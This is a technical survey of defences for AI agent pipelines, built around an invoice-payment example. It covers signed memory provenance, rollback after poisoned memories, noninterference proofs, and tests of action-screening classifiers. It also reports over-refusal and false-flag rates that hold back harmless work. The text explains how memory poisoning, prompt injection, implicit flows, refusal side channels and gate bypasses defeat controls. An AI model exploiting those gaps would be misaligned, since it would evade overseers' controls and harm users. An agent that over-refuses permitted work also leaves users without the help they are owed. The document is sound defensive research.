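*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory in which each entry records its writer, a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), the entries it came from and a digital signature. The signature covers every other field, so if someone changes the trust level without the writer's key, the signature no longer matches and the system drops the entry at the next retrieval. A fingerprint of each entry also goes into an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a "tombstone" to the log but leaves the original fingerprint there, so nobody can swap a marked note for a clean one without leaving a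 trace. To clear a marker, a reviewer has to write a new signed entry, which also leaves a trace.

The signature proves that nobody has altered the label since the writer signed it, but the label may have been wrong from the start. MemLineage calculates the level of a new entry *c* from its parents *p*:

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with weight w(*p*, *c*) > τ

Higher levels are less safe. The weight estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. If every retrieved entry gets a weight of 1, this is the union rule. If a model estimates the weights, a marker can disappear after repeated summaries. In Ouyang and Hou's example, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. With τ at 0.3, the marker remains after three rewrites, when the last weight is 0.44, but not after five, when it is 0.22.

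An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so an attacker or a bug that hides the parent also removes the marker. A stricter setting closes this gap by refusing consequential actions based on entries without recorded parents, but it also blocks a reminder that the user wrote directly.

#### Tests and overhead

In a scripted test with three memory attacks, a version with signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. Each attack was a single fixed scenario, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't estimate its success rate. Ouyang and Hou also had live models summarise an outside document into memory in one session and recall it in the next. GPT-5.3-codex took the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

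The overhead is negligible. Writing an entry took 0.21 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.72, while a call to a large model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds.

Like any tag, a signed label goes out of date if the verdict on E2 changes after the agent saves its note. The signed list of parents stays correct, so the gate can follow it back to E2 and look up the current verdict.

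MemLineage can also repair a held action by replacing only the suspect argument. Ouyang and Hou tested this on six banking tasks with an agent set up to accept whatever its tools returned. Without protection, all six attacks succeeded. Refusing suspect calls stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only two tasks. When the gate took the recipient and amount from a trusted bill, the agent completed four tasks and the attacks still failed. In the invoice pipeline, a similar rule could take the amount for P2 from the purchase order. This would underpay any supplier whose price had legitimately gone up, so a person should confirm the change.

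### Repairing a confirmed fault

Once a reviewer confirms that 8,400 is wrong, deleting E2 isn't enough. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an attack study in which agents had turned poisoned records into skills (stored procedures that they reuse). After the original records were deleted, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through these skills persisted.

Deleting too broadly removes good memories along with bad ones. In the tests in *MemSecBench* (2026), repair removed the bad memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, kept the good memories the user needed in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Searching for suspicious content doesn't solve this, because a false fact can look ordinary. *memorywire* (2026) reports a benchmark that scores repairs from 0 to 1, where doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score 0. Content detectors scored 0.036, and the most effective method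 used the recorded origin of each entry.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws everything derived from the faulty item. It then rebuilds the withdrawn items and returns each one to use only if it passes validation and everything it depends on is also valid. When the record of influence was complete, this cut the share of invalid memories still in use from 69.8–94.3% to zero. Rebuilding only the items judged worthwhile recovered 91 to 94% of what a full rebuild would have, using 57 to 76% of the resources. Such systems are still unusual. Ding and colleagues found a way to roll back in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed.

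#### Dependency-guided rollback in five stages

The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* covers the agent's plans and answers as well as its memory. It begins after a person or another program has identified the faulty memory.

1. **Build the graph.** The agent's software records which memories, tool results and earlier claims each step used. Coming later in the run doesn't by itself make a step a dependent.
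2. **Trace the fault.** The method finds the step that produced the faulty memory and follows the arrows forward.
3. **Check for independent support.** It spares a traced item that also rests on a sound source.
4. **Plan the repair.** It deletes the faulty memory, quarantines unsupported notes that repeat its facts, invalidates unsupported steps and selects the ones that the final answer needs.
5. **Replay.** It reruns the selected steps in their original order with the repaired memory, and reuses sound results from the old run.

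For the third stage, let F be the faulty memories and A₀ everything traced from them. An item *v* has independent support if

some direct source *p* of *v* is in neither F nor A₀

The user's request doesn't count as a source, because it starts a step but doesn't confirm the result. Suppose a note says that supplier 2 sent an invoice in March, citing both E2 and a delivery record. The note remains true whatever the invoice amount was, so the method keeps it.

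However, the rule as written spares any item that has one sound source, even if that source supports only part of the item. P2 takes its amount from E2 and its account number from R. Since R is sound, the rule would spare the 8,400 euro payment. It would also spare M, because E1 and E3 are sound. A pipeline that handles money needs a stricter test that requires a sound source for every field.

#### Does the repair last?

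The main test used GPT-4o on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. The researchers counted a case as recovered if the agent then gave the right answer. They reran each recovered case with the repaired memory to see whether the error came back. The last column below combines the two results.

| Repair method | Recovered | Error came back | Good memories kept | Model calls | Right both times |
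|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| A model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Dependency-guided | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
| The same, without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 98.6% | 6.5 | 65% |
| The same, replaying every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

Dependency-guided repair gives the best immediate result for the compute it uses, but it falls behind the model-based method when only lasting repairs are counted. It did worst on outdated memories that should have been deleted or updated earlier, where 78.1% of the errors returned. The support check spared 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, which may explain some of the recurrence, but removing the check changed the rate very little. Replaying every step cut the rate by nearly three quarters. For a monthly invoice job with a handful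 of steps, making 24 model calls is better than repeating the mistake in April.

On 50 harder cases, most with several faulty memories, dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. With dependency-guided repair, only 5.9% of errors came back. The method was given the correct diagnosis in both tests, and in practice a wrong diagnosis would make it repair the wrong place.

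### The rollback invariant

If engineers undo the effects of an agent's actions but don't correct its memory, the agent can repeat the damage. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that mistakes a network fault for a database crash. It shuts the database down and notes that a replacement is on the way. If an engineer restores only the database, the agent reads its notes, still treats the database as crashed and shuts it down again.

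He and Yu store beliefs in a graph in which each belief lists the evidence and earlier beliefs behind it. To roll back a false premise *p*, the system deactivates *p* and everything that rests on it. If a deactivated belief also has a sound source, the system tries to derive it again from the sound sources alone. Write J\*(*b*) for everything that belief *b* rests on, directly or indirectly. After the rollback, every active belief *b* satisfies the invariant:

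*p* ∉ J\*(*b*), or *b* is a newly derived replacement whose own sources exclude *p*

The proof is that the first pass leaves no active belief that rests on *p*, and the system adds only replacements that satisfy the second condition. He and Yu also prove that beliefs with no connection to *p* survive. Their rule is stricter than the support check in dependency-guided repair, which keeps a partly supported item as it stands. Under He and Yu's rule, M couldn't keep its total of 11,600 just because two of its three invoices were right.

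The invariant holds only if the graph lists every source, nobody can tamper with the graph, and *p* is the premise that was wrong. Something other than the agent must also be able to check the sources of each replacement. Even then, the invariant concerns only what a belief depends on, so a replacement can still be false for another reason.

The procedure can also reintroduce the error, because the step that derives a replacement receives the old belief's wording along with the sound sources. If the old wording is "spending rose sharply to 11,600", the model receives the wrong figure again, even though the new list of sources doesn't include it. The replacement should then carry the marker under the union rule. The pipeline can avoid this by giving the model only the question and the sound sources. He and Yu have tested their design only in a preliminary simulation of a cloud service, so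 the case for it rests on the argument.

### Correcting E2

Suppose the flag was right. The pipeline extracts invoice 2 again in a fresh context and reads 840. It accepts this new version, E2′, because the value passes the purchase-order check, not because the extraction model produced it a second time.

| Item | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | 8,400, rejected | still rejected, kept for the record |
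| E2′ | didn't exist | 840, passed |
| P2 | request for 8,400, held | old request cancelled, 840 paid |
| M | draft with a total of 11,600, held | new report with a total of 4,040, sent |
| Budget forecast | based on the old draft | rebuilt from the new report |
| P1 and P3 | 1,200 and 2,000, paid | unchanged |

The new P2 reads E2′ and R, and the new M reads E1, E2′ and E3. None of these inputs carries a marker, so under the union rule the new outputs have none, without anyone clearing a marker. If E3 were still in doubt, M would have to keep waiting. Any approval the manager had given for the old P2 lapses, because it covered a different amount.

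Decisions need the same treatment as figures. If the company's limit for postponing payments had delayed P3, the pipeline would have to redo that decision with the new total of 4,040, and P3 could then go out on time. The note about supplier 2's usual bill also has to be removed, along with anything later runs built from it.

### When the payment has already gone out

If the bank paid the 8,400 euros before the flag arrived, the pipeline can still correct M, the forecast and its memory, but it can't recompute P2. Running the payment step again with the right amount would send supplier 2 another 840 euros, for a total of 9,240.

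The repair therefore has to treat the payment as a fact. The bank's record is accurate and needs no marker, even though the figure that caused the payment was wrong. The new report should show that the company owed 4,040 euros this month, paid 11,600, and is due 7,560 back from supplier 2. The company can ask for a refund or deduct the amount from later invoices. Either is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. A compensating action passes through the gate like any other action, here with E2′ and the bank's record as its inputs.

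Designers can prepare for this by pairing each action with a compensating one. Database engineers call a sequence built this way a saga. Ding and colleagues note that sagas assume a suitable compensating action exists and that the system can work out the original state, but some external effects meet neither condition. For example, the supplier may refuse a refund, and a correction can't make readers forget a wrong report.

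*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the memory system. When someone retracts a belief, the system revokes the beliefs that came from it and quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them. It also records each resulting tool action as needing compensation if it is reversible, or as "leaked" if it is not. Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million possible states of the protocol and found none in which it missed a descendant whose dependency was on record. The system only records that compensation is needed, so after a payment someone still has to get the money back. Each tool also has one fixed classification, which suits payments badly because a company can often cancel a transfer until the bank settles it.

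Returning to a checkpoint can repeat external actions, as it did with LangGraph. Ding and colleagues explain that an outside service may not recognise the repeat because the restored agent words its requests slightly differently. The agent can then pay twice or reuse a single-use approval. The remedy is to keep a record of irreversible actions that the rollback does not erase. When the restored agent reaches P2 again, the pipeline returns the bank's original reply without sending another request.

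## What isolation can be proved, and under which assumptions

The gate releases P1 and P3 because the wrong figure in E2 is supposed not to have affected them. For a simple pipeline, there is a short proof that it did not. Real pipelines often break one of the proof's assumptions, and the published guarantees for AI agents differ mainly in which influences they do not cover.

### The isolation theorem

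The theorem applies to pipelines that meet four conditions:

1. The pipeline has no loops, so its steps can go in a list where each step comes after its inputs.
2. The output of each step *v* depends only on its recorded inputs *u*₁ to *uₖ* and on its own independent random draw r_v:

   out(*v*) = f_v(out(*u*₁), …, out(*uₖ*), r_v)

3. *S* is a fixed set of origins, and markers spread from it by the union rule.
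4. An action can leave the pipeline only through the gate, which releases it only if it carries no marker.

A model call fits this description because the random draw covers the sampling that makes a model answer the same prompt differently. An invoice or other outside document counts as a step without inputs.

**Theorem.** Replacing the values in *S* with any other values, while keeping everything else the same, including the random draws, does not change any released action.

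The proof is by induction along the list. Take a step *v* whose output carries no marker, and assume that all unmarked outputs before it are the same in both runs. Since *v* is not in *S*, the pipeline computes its output in both runs. None of its inputs carries a marker, because a marked input would have marked *v*'s output too. The inputs come earlier in the list, so they are the same in both runs. The random draw is also the same, so f_v returns the same output. If *v* has no inputs, its output depends only on the draw, which gives the base case. Therefore all unmarked outputs, including the released actions, are the same in both runs.

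In the invoice pipeline, *S* contains only E2. Whether E2's value is 8,400, 840 or eight million, P1 pays 1,200 euros and P3 pays 2,000. P2, M and the budget forecast may change, but the gate holds them. The result is true for every set of random draws, so the probability of each released action also stays the same.

The theorem assumes that *S* is fixed, so it compares only runs with the same markers. If the extraction step had read 840, the purchase-order check would have passed, and P2 and M would have gone out as well. Anyone who can see whether P2 went out therefore learns something about E2.

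#### Earlier results from databases

Database researchers have studied a similar property. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) calls a set of annotations "dependency-correct" if they connect each part of the input to every part of the output that might change with it. Connecting every part of the input to every part of the output meets this definition, so a correct scheme can still be useless. The ideal is the smallest correct set of annotations, but *Provenance Traces* (2008) reports that no program can compute it in general. A scheme that must work for arbitrary code therefore can't avoid some over-marking.

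*A Core Calculus for Provenance* (2013) points out that dependency-correctness also gives no guarantee about several independent changes at once. Suppose the company postpones P3 if either of the other two invoices exceeds 5,000 euros, and the extraction step has misread both as 8,400. Correcting only one leaves P3 postponed, but correcting both lets it go out on time. The union rule handles this case because it marks P3 if either input is suspect, and the isolation theorem holds when any number of marked values change together.

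### How each assumption can fail

Suppose a script infers the number format from E2 and saves it in a settings file. The step that prepares P3 reads the file, but the graph has no arrow for this dependency. If the inferred format is wrong, 2,000.00 becomes 200,000, and the gate releases the payment. The proof fails because P3 has a marked input that isn't on its list.

A tool that keeps running between calls can easily carry data from one call into its reply to a later one. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) ran such a tool in CaMeL's interpreter. The tool received a private email in its first call and repeated it in its reply to the second. CaMeL labelled the second reply public because it treated the reply as depending only on the current call. This error could occur only if someone had declared the tool free of side effects.

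Isolation can also fail if the marker is lost at a handoff. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proves that if a step drops a field that a later decision needs, two different situations can look identical from then on. Unless the gate can recover the field from a source it can verify, it must refuse the action or risk releasing one it should have withheld.

An allowed action can trigger another that bypasses the gate. Suppose the accounting program emails the supplier whenever someone saves a draft payment. Saving the draft of P2 looks like a local change, so the pipeline allows it, and supplier 2 receives an email, which never passed through the gate, saying that 8,400 euros is on its way. *CONTINUITY* lists complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate, among the seven conditions of its safety theorem. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) adds that this condition depends on how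 the system is deployed, so code alone can't guarantee it.

A marked value can decide whether a step runs, as in the rule that postpones P3 when the invoices total more than 10,000 euros. *PerMIT* (2026) proves that tracking only the data in a payment's arguments misses this kind of influence. In its example, an untrusted note says an invoice is overdue in one run and already settled in another. The agent pays in only one of the runs, but the system doesn't ask for confirmation, because none of the payment's arguments came from the note.

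The theorem covers such decisions if the pipeline follows Denning's remedy for implicit flows, which adds the marker whether or not the step runs. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL doesn't do this. It raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so if a secret value makes the program skip a line, the variable on that line keeps its old label.

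A shared quota can break isolation. Suppose the bank accepts at most 11,000 euros of payments a day, and the pipeline reserves each amount before the request reaches the gate. P1 and P2 reserve 9,600 euros, which leaves too little for P3. If E2 were 840, they would reserve only 2,040 euros and P3 would go out. P3 contains nothing from E2, but its release depends on E2 because E2 affects how much of the limit remains. Recording the remaining limit as an input would make the theorem hold again, but every later payment would then carry the marker. It is better to reserve the money only when the gate releases a payment.

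Suppose the register holds an old account number for supplier 3 and no check flags it. *S* then still contains only E2, and P3 sends 2,000 euros to the wrong account. All four conditions of the theorem are met, and its conclusion is true, because changing E2 wouldn't have changed P3. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out harm from a bad output that no check flags. The theorem that Zhan and colleagues prove for Airlock has the same limit, since it also takes the flagged origins as given.

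### Influence and correctness

The theorem only rules out influence, so in the last example payments P1 and P3 could still be wrong even though E2 didn't change them.

An error in E2 can be evidence of an error in E3 even when neither affects the other. If the extraction model has trouble with decimal commas, it may misread two invoices in separate calls. Replacing E2 would leave E3 unchanged, so the graph correctly has no arrow between them. A reviewer who finds the cause can mark the extraction model's version as the origin if the graph records that version as an input to each extraction. The marker then reaches all three amounts, and the gate holds every action that hasn't gone out yet.

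### Published guarantees for agents

The property in the theorem is generally called noninterference, which means that changing a marked value cannot change the contents of unmarked outputs. Security researchers usually state it in terms of secrets, where changing a secret value cannot change public outputs. The mathematics is the same if "marked" replaces "secret" and "unmarked" replaces "public".

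| Guarantee | Informal statement | Main assumption | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit secrecy, Costa and colleagues | Along the path the agent took, secret values can't change public ones | The model is deterministic, and the labels cover everything that tools read and write | The choice and order of tool calls, and timing |
| Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, Garby and colleagues | Secret inputs can't change public results, except by stopping the run from finishing | The program contains all data sources and labels them correctly | Whether the run finishes |
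| The same with endorsement, Garby and colleagues | Endorsing a value can't reveal a secret | Trust and secrecy are independent parts of a label | Whether the run finishes, and any effect of the endorsed value on trusted results |
| Sink noninterference, Aun and colleagues | What a tool sends to a destination depends only on data the destination may see | Each copy of the tool is isolated and starts without user data | When requests go out |

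#### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls that an agent made during a run, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible states of the stored data before it. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on all public values, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also agree on all public values.

Explicit secrecy compares a run only with other runs that make the same calls on different data. Suppose an agent reads E2, concludes that money is short and calls a tool that postpones P3. P3 is late in every run that makes this call, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy, even though the agent would have paid on time if E2 had been 840.

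The gate in FIDES is stricter than the formal property in this case. Each call also carries the label of the context in which the planner chose it, so a suitable policy would withhold the call to postpone the payment. But if the planner never pays supplier 3 and makes no call to postpone the payment, the gate has nothing to withhold.

Costa and colleagues decided against full noninterference because it would be too restrictive. Once a tool that might read secrets had run, the system would have to forbid any tool that might write public data. They point out that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on smartphones, makes the same compromise.

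The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same messages, but deployed models usually sample their answers. Fixing the random draws in advance, as in the isolation theorem, would probably extend the proof to sampled answers.

#### Noninterference in the LLMbda calculus

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language in which every value carries a label. Its programs can prompt a model, open a side conversation, clear a conversation and run code that the model has written. Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every program in the language, whereas the result for FIDES covers one fixed agent loop. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The verified code includes the interpreter that calls the model.

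Programs in this language may never finish, for example because a label check stops them. The theorem allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else. Let μ(*x*) be the probability of each public result *x* for one value of the secret, and ν(*x*) the probability for another value. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the rest is the chance that the run doesn't finish. The theorem says that some ω exists, also adding up to at most 1, such that

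μ(*x*) ≤ ω(*x*) and ν(*x*) ≤ ω(*x*) for every *x*

Suppose that when E2 is 8,400, a run pays supplier 3 the correct 2,000 euros with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck. When E2 is 840, it always pays 2,000. The theorem permits this, because ω can give 2,000 a probability of 1. Now suppose the run pays 2,000 with probability 0.9 for one value of E2 and 2,500 with probability 0.9 for the other. The theorem rules this out, because ω would have to give each amount a probability of at least 0.9, and probabilities can't total more than 1.

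Garby and colleagues also limit how far the two sets of probabilities can differ. Half the sum of the differences is at most the average chance of not finishing. In the permitted example, both quantities are 0.05. If a program always finishes, the two sets must be identical.

The proof uses a second version of the program's rules that skips a computation and substitutes an empty value as soon as the computation's label becomes secret. This version behaves the same whatever the secret is. It also produces each public result at least as often as the original, so its probabilities can serve as ω. For the invoice pipeline, this is like deleting E2 and its dependents from the graph and running the rest.

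##### Retries

Whether a single run finishes reveals little, but Garby and colleagues show that if each attempt reveals one bit, enough attempts can reveal an entire secret. CaMeL's retry loop is ordinary Python code outside the part that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues' agent instead tests its plan on simulated data until it works before using the real tools.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that write programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject forbidden actions before a program runs. The guarantee covers the whole system only if the surrounding code and the retry logic are also written in that language. In the invoice pipeline, a scheduler that restarts failed runs should therefore have its own node in the provenance graph.

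##### Endorsement

In the version with endorsement, each label has one part for trust and another for secrecy. Endorsing a value changes only the trust part, and the theorem guarantees that this can't leak secrets. The theorem offers much less protection against wrong figures. If a manager endorses E2 by mistake, the endorsement can't leak confidential data, but P2 can still pay 8,400 euros.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the calculus on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker has replaced. The agent had endorsed the contents in its plan before reading them. Without endorsement, the system blocks this attack, but it also blocks legitimate payments based on files.

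| Agent and model, no attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% |
| The same, without endorsement | 62.5% |
| LLMbda agent, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% |
| The same, without endorsement | 54.2% |
| CaMeL with its policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% |

The confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points or more in each direction, so it is uncertain how much an agent loses by giving up endorsement. The results still suggest that an agent with a proved guarantee can complete a useful share of its tasks. However, the proof assumes that every tool and data source is part of the program. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, since real tools interact with systems outside the program.

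#### Sink noninterference for tool brokers

A tool broker is a program that starts tools for an agent and handles their outside requests. Aun and colleagues consider tools whose code may be malicious even though a known publisher has signed it. Their guarantee says that the requests a tool sends to a destination *d* depend on only five things:

requests to *d* = F(call details, items *d* may see, stored state *d* may see, clock and random seed, replies)

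The broker enforces this by running separate copies of the tool. It gives the copy that can contact *d* only data that *d* may receive, so that copy has nothing to leak, whatever its code does. A similar design could protect P3 by preparing it in a copy that receives only E3 and R. This protection would not depend on the payment tool reading only its recorded inputs.

The proof assumes that a copy can communicate only through the broker, that the process it starts from has never held user data, and that the broker, operating system and labels are correct. It also treats call details, such as file names, as public. The guarantee covers only disclosure, so a tool can still send a harmful command to a destination it is allowed to contact.

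The broker must also decide which copies to create without looking at the hidden data. If it first ran the tool with all the data and made a clean copy only for each destination that run tried to contact, the contents of each request would be clean, but whether the request was sent would depend on the hidden data. Aun and colleagues tested this with a 64-bit secret, and the destination recovered all 64 bits over 64 calls. When the broker chose the copies from a list of destinations declared in advance, the destination recovered nothing. Rerunning a model without its marked input probably has the same weakness, because the first run, which includes the marked input, affects whether the rerun happens.

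Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with their full design, while the other setups they tried leaked in 5.9 to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The theorem does not cover timing, but running the copies one after another cut a measured timing leak from between 37.9 and 47.7 bits per second to at most 0.61.

### When a refusal becomes an input

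Chinaei points out that an agent can learn something from a refusal and act on it later, even though it never received the protected data. Suppose the gate tells the invoice agent that P2 is on hold, and the agent then delays P3 in case the whole batch has a problem. P3 contains nothing from E2, but it is late because of E2's marker. The isolation theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares only runs with the same markers.

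Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor records each refused call in the provenance graph and draws an arrow from it to the agent's next tool call. Nobody can see whether the refusal influenced the model, so the arrow is a guess based on timing. The monitor then blocks any call that such an arrow points to.

Chinaei tested the monitor on three hand-built attack scenarios, only one of which involved learning from a refusal. The monitor blocked all three, while a simpler system that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. The tests show that the extra arrows can catch this kind of influence, but they don't show how often the arrows would block harmless calls.

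In the invoice job, the monitor could block too much. If the agent requests P3 right after the gate refuses P2, the monitor blocks P3 as well. Read literally, the published algorithm then treats P3 as a new refusal and blocks the next call too, so one refusal could stop the rest of the run. Chinaei says the method can miss influence that appears only several steps later, which suggests that the working system may behave differently from the published algorithm.

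*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares a real agent with a reference agent that never makes requests planted by an attacker. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves that the real system keeps the reference system's integrity if a monitor refuses a defined class of requests once the agent has read untrusted data. The proof also requires the real agent to continue after each refusal in a way that still matches the reference agent, which never made the request. An agent that changes its plans because of a refusal may not meet this condition.

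For the invoice pipeline, a more precise remedy is to attach E2's marker to the gate's reply, so that only steps that read the reply inherit the marker. If one agent handles everything in a single conversation, it should request P1 and P3 before P2, so that it has already sent those requests when the refusal arrives.

The gate could also give the same "queued" reply to every payment request, whether it releases the payment or holds it. The agent then can't react to the marker, but it also can't try to resolve the problem. The accounts payable manager still needs to know that P2 is waiting, so code outside the agent should send the notice through a channel that the agent can't read.

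## Testing a scheme for leaks, lost work and attacks on availability

The isolation theorem applies only if no arrow is missing from the provenance graph and every action passes through the gate. A company can't establish either from its design documents, so it has to test the running pipeline. Tests also measure what the theorem doesn't cover, such as how much good work the gate holds back.

### What to count

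Suppose testers plant a wrong amount in E2 and flag it. The gate correctly holds P2 and M, but it also holds P3 by mistake, so only P1 goes out.

| Measure | Definition | Result in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | dependent actions that took effect after the flag | 0 of 2 |
| Wrong holds | unaffected actions that the gate held | 1 of 2 |
| Kept work | share of unaffected work that finished without being redone | 50%, if both payments count equally |
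| Time to containment | time from the flag until no dependent action can take effect | 0.4 seconds |
| Human reviews | decisions that people had to make | 2, on E2 and P3 |

A test should report all five measures together, because a gate can avoid all leaks by holding every action, or avoid all wrong holds by holding none. It should separately count dependent actions that took effect before the flag, because their number depends mainly on how fast the check is. Runs that never reach containment should stay in the results as failures, since leaving them out would make the typical time to containment look shorter than it was.

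Zhan and colleagues weight each task by the computing it needs, so losing a long analysis counts for more than losing a quick lookup. If the system refuses a healthy task's message to a marked one, they don't count the refusal against the healthy task.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the count of human reviews with figures for OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and a second agent approved 713 of those. The coding agent found a safer route for four of the seven refused actions, which left three for a person to review.

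Keeping this number low matters because people who review many requests tend to review them badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

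In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of individual requests. The accounts payable manager will therefore probably think harder about one question about E2 than about separate questions about P2, M and the forecast.

### How often false flags hold good work

Suppose the check wrongly flags each output with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it leaves one good output alone is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it leaves *k* good outputs alone is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The gate therefore holds an action that rests on *k* steps with probability

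1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In a run of 30 steps, a system that halts on any flag stops with the same probability for *k* = 30.

| False flags per output | Action resting on 5 steps | Action resting on 15 steps | Any flag in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 45.5% |
| 8.5% | 35.9% | 73.6% | 93.0% |

If each step has a 2% chance of being flagged, marking withholds an action that depends on five steps 9.6% of the time, while halting stops 45.5% of 30-step runs. This advantage comes entirely from the action depending on so few steps. If all 30 steps share one context, an action at the end depends on all of them, and marking also withholds it 45.5% of the time.

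The advantage over halting the whole run is also small in a small pipeline. P1 depends on two outputs, E1 and R, so if each output is falsely flagged 2% of the time, P1 is withheld in 4.0% of runs. Halting whenever any of the four outputs is flagged would stop 7.8% of runs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks only the blocked actions, reduced this to 0.4%. Even so, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. A refusal therefore doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason for it and usually finds another way.

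Marking doesn't reduce the number of false flags. If 2% of steps are falsely flagged, a 30-step run has 0.6 false flags on average, and a person or an automated process has to clear each one.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) measures false positives in a way that resembles halting on any flag. It counts a harmless task as a false positive if a defence refuses anything unnecessarily during it. One defence, MAGE, produced false positives in 3 of 10 database tasks, 2 of 10 terminal tasks and none of the 30 others.

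Counting refusals can overstate lost work. In Dai and Wang's tests of a coding agent, learned rules caused over-refusals in 58 of 300 cases (19.3%), but completion of the harmless tasks fell only from 49.0% to 42.0%. Some of the refused work would probably have failed anyway, so a test should measure lost work against the same pipeline without the scheme.

#### When flags come together

False flags often share a cause, as 22 of Maat's false alarms did. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering in automatic checks of mathematics answers. A small model answered each of 24,998 questions eight times, and the checker's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. Errors on fractions and square roots clustered strongly, while errors on units hardly clustered. Xin doesn't separate the effect of answer format from that of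 question difficulty.

A simple way to model clustering is to give each run its own rate of false flags while keeping the average at 2% (a beta-binomial model).

| Correlation between flags in a run | Action resting on 5 steps | Any flag in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.53 | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Clustering helps halting more than it helps marking, because it puts the same number of false flags into fewer runs. At a correlation of 0.53, halting stops only 7.2% of runs. But a run with any false flag then has more than eight on average, so most of its actions may have to wait and reviewers get many markers at once. Before building a marking scheme, a company should find out whether its check's false flags are scattered or come in batches. If they come in batches, fixing the rule that causes them may save more work than tracing dependents.

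### Faults that no check catches

Suppose 1% of outputs are bad and the check catches 90% of those. Then 0.1% of outputs are bad and unmarked. If the errors are independent, the share of 30-step runs with at least one such output is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3.0%

Even a perfect gate can't lower this figure, because there is no marker for it to read. The figure is 0.5% for an action that depends on five steps.

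A catch rate of 90% is plausible for current checkers. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewing agent refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of such actions from real sessions, but that estimate rests on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If 1% of outputs were bad, roughly 3 to 9% of 30-step runs would contain an unmarked bad output at those miss rates.

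A second checker lowers the floor. If two checkers were independent and each caught 90%, together they would catch 99%, and the floor would fall from 3.0% to 0.3%. Model-based checkers aren't independent, so the actual drop is smaller. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found that together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if they were independent.

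A second checker helps more if it is a different kind from the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a pair of reviews covered 56.7% of planted errors when one was by a different model, and 42.7% when both were of the same kind. The purchase-order check complements a model better than a second review by any model, because it uses a separate document and makes its comparison in code.

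### Planting faults

Waiting for real errors would take years at three invoices a month, so testers have to create them:

1. Write down which outputs each action really uses, without consulting the pipeline's own graph.
2. Run the pipeline with the test equipment in place but no fault.
3. Plant one known fault at a time, at each step and in each shared input, and confirm that it arrived.
4. Raise the flag at different moments: before any step reads the output, after a step has read it, while the action waits at the gate, and after the action has gone out.
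5. Record external actions at their destination.
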